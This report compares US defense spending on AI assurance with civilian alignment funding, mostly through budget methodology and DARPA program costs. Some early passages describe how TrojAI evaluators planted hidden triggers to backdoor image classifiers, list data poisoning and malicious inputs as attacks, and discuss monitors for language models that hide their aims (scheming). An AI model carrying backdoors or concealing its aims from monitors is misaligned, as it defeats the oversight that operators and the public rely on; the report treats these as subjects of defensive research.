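# US defense spending on AI assurance compared with civilian funding for AI alignment

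## What counts as AI assurance and as alignment research, and what counts as spending?

The US Defense Department and American intelligence agencies pay for research and testing meant to show that artificial intelligence (AI) systems work as intended and hold up when an adversary interferes with them. This work is called AI assurance. Philanthropies, AI companies and government safety institutes in several countries pay for research meant to keep advanced AI under human direction, much of which is called alignment research. Nobody publishes an official total for either. Anyone comparing the two has to estimate the totals from budget volumes, contract notices and grant lists, and the results depend heavily on what counts as assurance or alignment research and on which of several meanings of "spending" is used.

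### Assurance, testing and alignment

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job, within a defined scope and over its whole life, without unacceptable risk. The grounds take the form of an assurance case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Nobody can show that a complex AI system carries no risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. As a spending category, AI assurance covers the research, testing and evidence-gathering that go into an assurance case, including work on resistance to attack.

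Detecting a hidden trigger is a good example. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of an intelligence research program called TrojAI, describes how the program's evaluators planted such triggers. They pasted pictures of traffic signs onto street scenes, added a small red polygon to some of the pictures, changed the labels on those pictures, and trained a model on the whole set. The model learned to read a clean sign correctly and to misread it when the polygon appeared. The evaluators often put the polygon on other kinds of sign too, with the correct labels, so that the model would learn the combination of sign and polygon rather than the polygon alone. A model like this can pass an ordinary accuracy test because ordinary test images contain no red polygons.

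Research teams then wrote software to tell the sabotaged models from the clean ones. Over the life of the program, the evaluators trained 19,264 models for this purpose, about half of them with triggers. Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it, while others worked backward to reconstruct the trigger. False alarms were a persistent problem for both approaches because a badly trained model also misclassifies things consistently, and its errors can look like sabotage from the outside.

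Test and evaluation is the Pentagon's formal process for checking whether a system meets its requirements, first during development and then in realistic use. It supplies much of the evidence for assurance. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) repeats a definition of testing as the activity that produces the evidence an assurance argument needs.

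Suppose testers show 1,000 aerial photographs to a drone's image classifier, which has to pick out trucks, and 50 of the photographs contain one (the numbers are invented). The classifier flags 60 photographs and is right about 40 of them. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 40/60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of real trucks that it finds, is 40/50, or 80%. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 answers that are correct, is (40 + 930)/1,000, or 97%. The accuracy figure is weak evidence that the classifier works well, because one that never flagged anything would score 95%.

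Testers cannot try a model on every possible photograph, so the choice of test images matters a great deal. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats comprehensive testing as impractical for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can alter those outputs, and some models are too opaque to inspect. Under *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing, the independent test set must share no images with the training data, must include examples unlike those in training, and must be kept from the developers. Testers must also try the model as part of the whole system, with its hardware and human operators, and consider whether compressing the model to fit a new platform has changed its behavior. The manual's December 2024 edition concentrates on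 classifiers and similar systems that learn from labeled examples. It leaves out generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature.

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and the science of evaluating models. One problem in the field is detecting whether a language model is hiding its aims, which researchers call scheming. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists a grant to Apollo Research, a group founded in London, to build "black box scheming monitors" for AI agents. A black-box monitor has access to what an agent reads, writes and does, but not to its internal workings, so it has to rely on behavior to detect undisclosed aims. A model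 that hides its aims well will behave in tests much like a model with nothing to hide, so investigators have to create situations where concealment would benefit the model. By contrast, the TrojAI evaluators planted the triggers themselves, so they knew the correct answers.

The two fields may well use some of the same techniques, so it is safer to sort money by the stated purpose of the work than by its methods.

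### Who pays

On the defense side, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds ambitious research for the military. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which ran TrojAI, does the same for the intelligence agencies. It belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, outside the Defense Department, so calling its money "defense" spending is slightly loose. The CDAO issues guidance and coordinates shared tools for testing AI. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) says the aim is to give commanders, buyers and taxpayers "justified confidence" in the results. The Pentagon's test offices, one for developmental and one for operational testing, set the rules and review the plans, while test agencies in the armed services run many of the trials.

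Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders. Government safety institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models from the most advanced companies. The AI companies pay their own employees to do alignment research on the systems they build and sell.

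### From a request to a payment

US federal money passes through four stages. The President requests it. Congress enacts it, giving an agency budget authority, which the Congressional Budget Office defines as the money available to the agency for a specific purpose. The agency then obligates it by entering a legally binding commitment, such as a contract or a grant. Finally, the government spends it by issuing paychecks and progress payments.

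Contract ceilings and reporting years can also cause confusion. A contract ceiling is the most that an agency may order under a contract over its life, and agencies often order far less. The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30, while philanthropies more often report by calendar year. Fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, therefore shares nine months with calendar 2026 and three with calendar 2025.

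Spending figures for the same program can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. In mid-2025 the Pentagon requests $10 million for fiscal 2026 to test image classifiers on drones. Congress appropriates $8 million. In May 2026 the Pentagon signs a five-year contract with a ceiling of $45 million and commits $6 million to the first batch of work. By September 30 the contractor has completed and billed for $2 million of that work, and the government has paid the bill.

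| Figure for the invented program | Amount | Where a reader would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | The Pentagon's budget request |
| Enacted for fiscal 2026 | $8 million | The appropriations act and its tables |
| Obligated by September 30, 2026 | $6 million | Contract and grant records |
| Spent by September 30, 2026 | $2 million | Payment records |
| Contract ceiling over five years | $45 million | The contract announcement |

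Any of the first four amounts can correctly be called the program's cost in fiscal 2026. The ceiling cannot, though it is the number most likely to reach a headline. Adding any of these amounts together would count the same dollars more than once. The amount spent also depends on whether the year is fiscal or calendar. If the government pays another $3 million between October and December, the program has spent $2 million in fiscal 2026 and $5 million in calendar 2026. Defense research money normally stays open to new commitments for two years, so the $2 million that Congress provided but the agency has not yet committed may later appear as an obligation made in fiscal 2027 with fiscal 2026 money.

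Budget tables mix the stages in a single row. Most of the defense work covered here is funded through the appropriation for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E). Agencies explain their RDT&E requests in yearly justification books, which divide program elements into projects and projects into components, and the Pentagon also publishes a summary of every program element. The latest summary is the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). "Department of War" has been a secondary name of the Defense Department since September 2025, and this report uses the older name. One row covers the Army's basic research in AI and machine learning, which is general AI research, not assurance. It shows $9.9 million for fiscal 2025, $17.0 million enacted for fiscal 2026, and a blank for the fiscal 2027 request. The blank could mean that the Army wants to end the work or that it has moved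 the work to another row. The whole table, including the fiscal 2025 column headed "Actuals", measures total obligational authority, which is the amount the department may commit, regardless of how much it has paid so far.

Most defense money is discretionary, meaning that Congress approves it in yearly appropriations acts. Mandatory defense money comes through other laws, recently a reconciliation law, which follows a separate budget procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the defense money in the 2025 reconciliation law at $156.2 billion, available until September 30, 2029, but the same service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) gives approximately $152 billion. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters in April 2026 that the department had again asked for mandatory money partly to have more freedom over when to commit it.

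That freedom makes research programs harder to trace. The 2025 law assigned money to broad purposes and particular weapon systems, without the usual explanatory statement tying each provision to a budget line. Sources also assign the money to different years. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* counts it as fiscal 2025 appropriations, whereas the Pentagon's summary lists its plan for using the research portion under fiscal 2026. A request for mandatory money is also less certain than an ordinary one, because it depends on Congress passing a further law. As of September 3, 2026, Congress had not passed even the regular defense appropriations act for fiscal 2027, so the fiscal 2027 figures published by then are proposals from the administration or congressional committees.

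### Three defense counts and two civilian ones

It is useful to distinguish three ways of counting assurance spending, since none is obviously right. The narrow defense count includes only research programs whose stated purpose is AI assurance, such as TrojAI.

The middle defense count adds identifiable budget lines for AI testing, which pay for software tools, the staff who use them, and the ranges where they try systems out.

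The wide defense count adds an assumed share of AI program budgets to cover the testing done inside those programs. When a drone program pays its contractor to test the classifier, the cost may not appear under its own heading. The Pentagon's current doctrine increases this hidden spending, since the developmental testing guidebook calls for testing to be "pervasive" throughout development. That is probably sound engineering, but the more a program combines testing with its other work, the less of the testing cost an outsider can find in the budget. The wide count therefore rises or falls with the assumed share.

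The narrow civilian count includes only alignment research. The wide civilian count includes all AI safety funding, the category funders usually report, and so adds governance, security, training and field-building. The two counts can differ even within a single round of grants. The announcement that listed the scheming monitors covered 11 grantees and a little over $5 million, and another grant went to the California Institute of Technology for detecting protein-based biological threats. The monitors belong in both civilian counts, but the threat detection belongs only in the wide one. Much of what interests Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also belongs only in the wide count. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists liability laws, labeling requirements and certification of data centers among his priorities.

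The two sides also differ in geography, since the defense counts cover only the US government and the civilian counts cover the world. The American share of civilian funding is hard to separate. An American foundation may support a British research group that employs people in several countries, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner. Sorting the money by the funder's home, the grantee's home or the researcher's location would give three different splits.

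Money also passes through several organizations before it is spent. Manifund warns that its figures are often best guesses and that some sums may appear in more than one row, as when Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot, a training organization with its own row. Isolating the American share would require knowing the full chain of payments behind each grant, which funders seldom publish. Counting worldwide funding can only enlarge the civilian total, so the mismatch in geography might explain a result in which defense spending is lower, but not one in which it is higher.

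## How can AI assurance money be found in the Pentagon's budget documents?

The Pentagon's summary of its research budget stops at the program element, which can hold dozens of separate efforts. Anyone looking for AI assurance money has to read the more detailed descriptions in the justification books. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did this for AI as a whole in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (2020). They got very different totals from the same books, depending on the level at which they added up the money. These problems are worse for assurance, because it is a smaller category than AI and its terms are vaguer.

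### Program elements, projects and components

DARPA's Defense Research Sciences is a program element for basic research. In the fiscal 2020 budget books, it contained six projects with 50 components in total ("component" is CSET's word for the smallest unit). Each unit has a description and a name or number. The books listed costs for program elements and projects for fiscal 2018 through 2024, but they listed component costs only through fiscal 2020, and for some projects they listed none.

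A research program that belongs in the narrow defense count may appear only as part of a larger project. DARPA's Assured Autonomy, for example, was in an applied-research project called Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis, which also funded systems that understand human speech and answer questions. Counting the whole project as assurance would include the speech research, and leaving it out would omit Assured Autonomy.

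### What CSET searched

Konaev and colleagues started with the fiscal 2020 research budget books of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and DARPA, and kept only the three early stages of research (basic, applied and advanced), which the Pentagon calls science and technology. This left 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 components.

They then searched the descriptions with two lists of keywords. The AI list, which came from an earlier CSET project on scientific papers, had roughly 100 terms, including "neural network", "reinforcement learning", "speech recognition" and "image processing". The autonomy list included "robot", "swarm" and "unmanned", but also very general words such as "algorithm" and "predictive". The AI terms matched 13 program elements, 62 projects and 287 components. The autonomy terms matched 44 program elements, 201 projects and 789 components. Of these components,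 198 matched both lists.

The team searched each level separately, so a component can match even if the project and program element that contain it don't, and a program element can match even if none of its components do. This causes most of the odd results below.

### Three ways of adding the money

The component sum adds the cost of every matching component. The program-element sum adds the full cost of every matching program element, including any unrelated work. The maximum starts from the program-element sum, then adds the full cost of matching projects in other program elements and the cost of matching components in other projects.

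| Fiscal 2018 to 2020 together, $ million | Component sum | Program-element sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, AI | 1,586 | 3,110 | 4,200 |
| Army, AI | 1,194 | 896 | 2,227 |
| Navy, AI | 2,465 | 1,417 | 3,655 |
| Air Force, AI | 642 | 481 | 1,482 |
| All four, AI (added here) | 5,887 | 5,904 | 11,564 |
| Navy, autonomy | 4,866 | 1,885 | 5,345 |

These totals cover three years. Per year, DARPA's AI research comes to about $530 million counted by component, $1.04 billion counted by program element, and $1.4 billion at most. The fiscal 2020 portion was still a request, because the budget books came out in March 2019.

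DARPA's program-element sum exceeds its component sum by $1,524 million, mainly because the three DARPA program elements that matched the AI terms also include unrelated research. In one of them, Defense Research Sciences, only 19 of 50 components matched, and those 19 cost $483 million over three years. The whole program element cost $2.9 billion over seven years, or about $1.24 billion over three if the money was spread evenly. Counting the whole program element instead of the 19 components adds roughly $760 million, about half of the gap.

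The maximum adds another $1,090 million for matching projects and components in DARPA's other program elements. This amount includes some unrelated work because a matching project counts in full.

The three figures also limit how much of the $3,110 million could have gone to matching components. At most $1,090 million of the $1,586 million component sum can lie outside the three program elements, because the maximum already includes every matching component outside them. AI components inside the program elements therefore total between $496 million and $1,586 million, or 16% to 51% of the program-element sum. The rest is other research, or money that DARPA did not divide among components.

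The Air Force's only AI program element was University Research Initiatives, whose description lists artificial intelligence as a priority alongside nanotechnology and sensor networks. None of that element's six components matched, so the Air Force's $481 million by program element and its $642 million by component do not overlap at all.

For autonomy, the Navy's component sum of $4,866 million is more than twice its program-element sum of $1,885 million. Only two of the Navy's program elements matched the autonomy terms, while 108 of its components did. At least $2,981 million of the component money, or 61%, was in program elements whose own descriptions contained none of the keywords, because the two that matched could account for no more than their own total. Konaev and colleagues do not explain the Navy result specifically, but they note that each service writes its descriptions in its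 own style, and they suggest that differences in how the agencies divide money among the three levels may account for some of the discrepancy. If a service describes its program elements in general terms, a keyword search of those descriptions will miss money that a search of component descriptions finds.

For all four agencies together, the component sum and the program-element sum for AI are almost the same, at about $5.9 billion. This is a coincidence and doesn't show that both are about right. DARPA's program-element sum is far higher than its component sum, the other three agencies' program-element sums are lower than their component sums, and the differences nearly cancel.

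"Maximum" is also a slightly misleading name. The figure is the most that this set of keywords can find, so it omits relevant work described in other words. It may also count some money twice, since the published definition does not expressly exclude matching components of a non-matching project within a matching program element.

The component sum is the best starting point for estimating assurance spending. It is probably too low, because some projects have no component costs listed, but one phrase in a general description can't add a billion dollars to it.

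### Eleven mentions of "trust"

The CSET team considered trust essential to people and machines working together, so they also searched for the word "trust". It appeared in 11 of the 287 AI components (3.8%) and 18 of the 789 autonomy components (2.3%). Some components may be in both groups, so adding the 11 and the 18 could count some twice.

The 11 components concerned with trust are about 4% of the Pentagon's AI research components, but their share of the money could be quite different because components vary so much in size. The eight AI components in the Navy's Defense Research Sciences program element cost $846 million over three years, or about $106 million each, while the 19 in DARPA's program element of the same name averaged $25 million. Eleven components would cost about $280 million, or 5% of the component sum for AI, at DARPA's average size and $1.16 billion, or 20%, at the Navy's.

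A description can also mention trust in one sentence while most of the money goes to something else. Even where trust is the main subject, the research may be about people. The Air Force's work on "Human Trust and Interaction" studied what influences how airmen interact with autonomous systems. This is useful, but whether the systems deserve that trust is a separate question. The team cites the 2003 friendly-fire accidents involving the Patriot air defense system, which investigators blamed partly on operators trusting the automation too much. Assurance research would have to establish how much the operators should have trusted it.

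The team did not publish a count or a dollar figure for AI safety and security. They read the program descriptions and concluded that most did not mention features such as robustness, reliability, interpretability or assurance. Experts who saw the analysis, including some in the Defense Department, largely agreed. This is reasonable evidence that assurance was not a routine theme in 2020.

### The limits of the method

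Konaev and colleagues say they are "moderately confident" in their estimates and suggest reading them as a sign of priorities, not only as dollar amounts. The program descriptions in the budget documents are often too short to show what the technical work involves. Program managers knew that AI was in favor, so some may have added the term to programs that use little of it. The military services also differ in how much detail they provide.

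The search covered only early research. It left out prototypes, system development and the accounts that fund test ranges, so it could not have found most of what belongs in the middle defense count. It also left out Pentagon offices other than DARPA. A Bloomberg Government analysis of the same year's budget, which the team cites, used fewer keywords but included the later stages of development, and it found 222 AI activities.

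Missing component costs can also create a false trend. The maximum for AI across all four agencies fell 22%, from $4,139 million in fiscal 2020 to $3,234 million in fiscal 2021, while the program-element sum rose slightly, from $2,048 million to $2,104 million. The fall is very likely an artifact, because the books gave no component costs after fiscal 2020, so the maximum no longer included them.

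### Adapting the search to assurance

A search for assurance spending needs two lists of search terms, one for AI and one for assurance, and should require a match from each in the same component description. CSET's list of AI terms is a good start, but it predates the spread of chatbots and lacks "large language model", "generative AI" and "foundation model". It could easily miss a component that funds language model testing.

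The other list would cover assurance. Obvious candidates are the attributes the CSET team looked for by hand: robustness, resilience, reliability, trustworthiness, traceability, explainability, interpretability and assurance. More specific terms would help, such as "data poisoning" (corrupting the examples from which a model learns), "backdoor", "adversarial attack", "red team" (people who try to make a system fail) and "verification and validation". These should produce fewer false hits but will miss programs whose managers describe the work in plainer language.

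The general terms will produce many false hits. The CSET team did not attempt a keyword count of AI safety for this reason, because words like "robust", "resilient" and "security" are everywhere in military writing. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026), the comptroller's guide to the fiscal 2027 request, mentions a "robust talent pipeline" of skilled tradespeople, "resilient communications" and "assured" navigation. "Test and evaluation" is even worse because it is part of the appropriation's name, so a search that isn't limited to the descriptions will match every page that prints that name.

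Requiring an AI term removes many of these false hits, but some of the remaining matches are still ambiguous or wrong. In fiscal 2020 the Army funded research on "AI-enabled cyber security that is robust to enemy deception". The phrase matches both lists, but it could mean using AI to defend a network, making the AI itself hard to deceive, or both. Only the second is clearly AI assurance. In the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, an official described $200 million for automation and AI to speed up audits of the department's accounts, which is not AI assurance.

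Somebody therefore has to read every match and decide what the component is mainly for, and readers will disagree about borderline cases. For example, the CSET team's list of DARPA programs on safe and secure AI includes Learning with Less Labels and Lifelong Learning Machines, whose titles suggest they are at least as much about making models learn better as about safety or security. A narrow count should probably exclude both unless their descriptions state an assurance purpose.

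Finding what the search missed is harder. Reading a random sample of the components that did not match would give an estimate of the search's recall, the share of relevant components it found. No sample would reveal classified work, intelligence programs such as TrojAI, or testing that a contractor does within a larger AI program.

### The headline totals

The wide defense count must start from a total for AI programs, but the definitions behind the Pentagon's published totals change from year to year. Konaev and colleagues report that for fiscal 2020 the department listed $927 million for AI, to be spent through its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Project Maven, an image-recognition effort, and a separate $3.7 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. For fiscal 2021 the figures were $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy.

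The best-known figure for fiscal 2026 is $13.4 billion, often cited as a total for "AI and autonomy". The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) describes it as money for "autonomous and remotely operated systems" and does not mention AI in that entry. The confusion seems to have started at the budget briefing, where a reporter asked for the total AI request and a senior official gave the autonomy figure, explaining that the department was giving autonomy its own section for the first time. The total included $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $210 million for ground vehicles, and $1.2 billion for the software and other technology that connects them.

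The Department of Defense transcript gives "$7.34 million" for underwater systems, which must be an error. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) gives $734 million. With that figure, the parts add up to $13.2 billion, close enough to the $13.4 billion total for rounding to explain the difference. The magazine's headline also shows how the whole sum came to be labeled AI.

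A drone with a human pilot on the ground counts toward the $13.4 billion even if it has no AI on board. It is unclear how much of the money involves AI. In CSET's data for 2018 to 2020, only a quarter of the autonomy components also matched the AI terms, but those were research efforts, and the proportion may be quite different for purchases. The money is also spread across many budget lines. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) reports a search of the budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated", with 62 of the matches in procurement documents.

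The full fiscal 2026 request combined $848.3 billion in discretionary funding with $113.3 billion in mandatory funding. The Department of Defense summary does not divide the $13.4 billion between the two.

For fiscal 2027 the department requested $1.45 trillion, of which $1.1 trillion is discretionary and $350 billion mandatory. The totals for AI and autonomy are several times larger than before, mostly because of the mandatory request.

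| Request | Amount | The department's label | Mandatory part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | Not shown separately |
| Fiscal 2027 | $54.0 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | At least $39.2 billion |
| Fiscal 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control | At least $46.0 billion |

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control is the Pentagon's effort to connect information and commanders across the armed services. Elsewhere in the same volume, the Department of War calls the entire $58.5 billion an investment in AI. It lists $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure, $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing systems and workflows, $2.3 billion for two command-and-control systems, and $2.2 billion for research and development on AI itself. These add up to $57.3 billion, and the department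 does not describe the remaining $1.2 billion in the list.

The computing money would pay for government-owned AI infrastructure, regional computing centers and smaller units for use in the field. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $33.7 billion of it under procurement and $12.3 billion under operation and maintenance. None of it is in RDT&E, so a search modeled on CSET's would miss the largest AI item in the request. The department describes the money as a multi-year investment, so comparing the full $46.0 billion with one year of philanthropic grants would exaggerate the difference.

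The mandatory request also lists $2.9 billion for items with AI in the title: $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and $500 million for a set of demonstration projects. Both are RDT&E. The $58.5 billion may already include them, so adding them could count the same money twice.

Most of the autonomy total comes from a program called Drone Dominance, which shows how badly a count by program element could misstate assurance spending. The full mandatory request for Drone Dominance is $53.6 billion, but the autonomy total includes only $39.2 billion of it because the other $14.4 billion is for defenses against drones. The Department of War puts all $53.6 billion in a single research line for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the group as a little-known office that works with US commandos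 to test and evaluate systems, and reports that its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

An automated search that matched "autonomous" and "test" in this line could count more than $50 billion as assurance spending. The department's breakdown of the line mentions testing under a $4.5 billion item for software that lets drones work together, and that item also funds development. The rest of the line goes to buying drones, supplying them in the field, training people to use them and defending against enemy drones.

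None of the headline totals for either year separates out assurance spending. The Department of War promises resources to "objectively evaluate the performance of our AI tools in real time" and to test new autonomous systems, but it gives no amount. A wide count based on these totals therefore has to assume both which spending to include and what share of it goes to assurance. If testing took 1% of AI spending (an invented figure), it would come to $585 million on the full $58.5 billion, $125 million with computing infrastructure excluded, and $22 million on AI research and development alone. Excluding the infrastructure is probably sensible, because most of that money would buy hardware and data centers. Some of the hardware could run tests of AI models, but the totals don't show how much.

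### Can the department count its own AI work?

A complete internal list of AI projects would be a better base than the headlines. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the Defense Department's attempt to compile one. It found that the department had begun to identify and report its AI activities, but that the inventory had limitations, including the omission of classified activities. It also found that none of the department's nine AI strategies and plans fully described the resources and investments involved.

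GAO found the gap in an inventory of activities, not a budget, and the department may have improved the inventory since then. The gap would still matter for the fiscal 2027 request. The only public explanation of the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence is one sentence, that it will "accelerate disruptive capabilities", and the details are classified, so an outside count will miss any of that money meant for testing.

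## How much do DARPA and IARPA spend on AI assurance research?

DARPA and IARPA organize their research into named programs with stated purposes, so their assurance work is easier to identify than anyone else's. The cost of that work is harder to determine. For fiscal 2025, the latest year with a useful figure, published spending comes to only $19 million, all of it for one DARPA program. Four other programs could raise the total to as much as $95 million, but their costs are assumed. The narrow count of defense spending is therefore between $19 million and $95 million.

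### Seven DARPA programs

DARPA started its Explainable AI program in May 2017 to fund systems that could explain their outputs to users, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and indicate how they would behave in the future. Explanations count as assurance because they give users reason to trust or doubt a system, although a convincing explanation can still be wrong. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, from the same period, funded research on continually checking vehicles and other machines with learned components while they operate.

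DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) opened a third program, on deliberate attacks, to bidders in February 2019. According to slides DARPA released in 2020, an adversary can attack a machine learning system by poisoning its training data, exploiting quirks of its sensors, or feeding the finished model a malicious input. The slides list eroding trust in the system and gaining control of it later as motives for poisoning. TrojAI's planted triggers are an example of the second motive.

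Newer programs continue this work. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) tries to build AI that is easier to trust by design. AI Quantified tries to measure AI systems' capabilities well enough to support mathematical guarantees. SABER is building a team that attacks battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. DARPA issued the program's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), in March of that year. BAE Systems, a defense contractor, won a SABER contract dated February 1, 2026, according to SAM Daily, a site that republishes federal contracting notices. The contract came nearly eleven months after the solicitation, so SABER's funding and its contract may fall in different fiscal years.

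CLARA is the newest of these programs. Grosof (2026), who manages it, describes it in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* as basic research aimed at new foundations for learning and reasoning "that can provide high assurance". Proposals were due on April 10, 2026. Granted AI, a grant-search service, lists awards of up to $2 million each over 24 months, or $1 million a year. A hypothetical ten awards at that maximum would cost $10 million a year.

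Only ANSR has yearly funding figures, which come from *Intelligent Partnership in War*, an article by an analyst at Forecast International, a defense market research firm.

| Program | Purpose | Yearly dollars | Basis for the dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Let AI systems explain their outputs to users | Not established | None |
| Assured Autonomy | Keep checking machines with learned components as they operate | Not established | None |
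| GARD | Protect machine learning from deliberate deception | Not established | None |
| ANSR | Combine learning with explicit reasoning to make autonomous systems trustworthy | $9.62 million, $14 million, $19 million and $4 million for fiscal 2023 to 2026 | Fiscal 2026 justification book, as transcribed by Forecast International |
| AI Quantified | Measure AI capabilities well enough to guarantee performance | Not established | None |
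| SABER | Find the weaknesses of battlefield AI by attacking it | Not established | None |
| CLARA | Develop new foundations for high-assurance learning and reasoning | Up to $1 million a year per award | Granted AI's listing, not a budget book |

### ANSR, year by year

ANSR combines neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules and facts that a person can read. Suppose a drone's neural network reports a truck in the middle of a lake. A symbolic component with a rule that trucks do not drive on open water could reject the report and show which rule the report broke. The network alone would supply a label and perhaps a confidence score, which would do little to help an operator understand what went wrong.

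DARPA's official ANSR page gives the program's purpose as "high levels of trust in autonomous systems". The narrow count goes by stated purpose, so it includes ANSR's entire budget. But the program also pays for better AI. Forecast International describes a hope that hybrid systems will cope with situations unlike their training data, which would make them more capable as well as easier to trust. Nobody can divide the budget between those two benefits from outside, and in a hybrid design they may not be separable.

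| Fiscal year | ANSR, $ million | Running total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.62 | 9.62 |
| 2024 | 14.00 | 23.62 |
| 2025 | 19.00 | 42.62 |
| 2026 | 4.00 | 46.62 |

The average is $11.7 million a year, but the largest annual amount is almost five times the smallest. DARPA's assurance research would look much smaller in a comparison that used fiscal 2026 than in one that used fiscal 2025, even if DARPA had replaced ANSR with newer programs of the same size.

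Forecast International credits all four figures to DARPA's fiscal 2026 justification book, published in June 2025, but the first, $9.62 million for fiscal 2023, probably came from an earlier edition. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), part of the fiscal 2020 book, gives program costs only for the year just finished, the current year and the year of the request. If the fiscal 2026 book has the same layout, its program costs start with fiscal 2024. The $46.62 million total would then combine figures from at least two books and from different stages of the budget, with the last $4 million only a request.

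The figures therefore remain a trade analyst's transcription, not confirmed against the official book. The Department of War's summary of research programs is not detailed enough to confirm them. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* offers a weak check, listing $5.4 million in ANSR funding for SRI, a research institute in California. That is about 12% of $46.62 million, a plausible share for one of several research teams, but it would also be a plausible share of $35 million or $60 million.

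Changes made after a budget is published probably matter less. DARPA's information and communications program element fell from $392.8 million to $379.6 million in fiscal 2018, entirely because of a transfer to small-business research. For fiscal 2020, DARPA requested $442.6 million for the same element and ended up with $416.9 million, about 6% less, according to HigherGov's budget-search page *Information & Communications Technology*. A similar cut to ANSR's funding in its largest year would remove a little over $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of the programs that have no figure at all.

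### What the budget move does to the series

Through fiscal 2025, DARPA paid for this work from its Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis project (IT-04), part of the information and communications program element. Congress provided $364.8 million for the whole element in fiscal 2025. DARPA requested nothing for the element in fiscal 2026 because its efforts were moving elsewhere.

The AI project kept its name but moved to a new program element, Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics, where its number is MSL-05. The program element's name makes the project easy to miss when looking for AI research. HigherGov lists "assured neuro-symbolic reasoning" in the new project, along with work on AI robustness and quantification that appears to be SABER and AI Quantified. This supports Forecast International's account of where ANSR went but doesn't confirm its dollar figures.

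Looking only at the old project, ANSR seems to have ended in fiscal 2025, while the new project alone shows a $4 million program with no history. A full count of ANSR's funding requires joining the two records by program name and counting each year once.

Forecast International attributes the fall from $19 million to $4 million to two causes: the move and, probably, the program's approaching end. The second is the better explanation, because moving a program to another account should not by itself make it cheaper, and a program that began in fiscal 2023 could well be finishing by fiscal 2026. The move could explain the fall only if some of ANSR's money went to a budget line that the $4 million does not include.

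The fiscal 2026 figure for ANSR may omit overhead. The new program element has a separate project for security, contractor support, network equipment and administration, and DARPA allocates those costs across its research programs. A full accounting would add ANSR's share.

### What a DARPA program usually costs

AI Quantified and SABER need some estimate, because leaving them out would count their cost as zero. The fiscal 2020 volumes help because they give official costs for individual programs. The costs of the eight programs below come from the information and communications volume and DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019).

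| Program | Subject | Fiscal 2019, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| RADICS | Restoring the power grid after a cyberattack | 27.3 |
| RF Machine Learning Systems | Machine learning for radar and radio | 27.0 |
| Human Social Systems | Testing models of human societies | 26.6 |
| Spectrum Collaboration Challenge | Radios that share frequencies intelligently | 25.2 |
| Cyber-Hunting at Scale | Finding intruders in large networks | 21.8 |
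| Synergistic Discovery and Design | Automated scientific discovery | 20.0 |
| HACCS | Software agents that neutralize hostile networks of hijacked computers | 19.0 |
| World Modelers | Warnings of famine, migration and similar crises | 16.0 |

The eight average $22.9 million. ANSR's $19 million in fiscal 2025 was therefore probably an ordinary sum for an established DARPA program, though the eight are not a random sample and prices have risen since 2019. New programs tend to cost less. RF Machine Learning Systems cost $10 million in fiscal 2018 and $27 million a year later, and ANSR began at $9.62 million. A reasonable estimate for AI Quantified or SABER in fiscal 2025 is thus about $10 million to $27 million.

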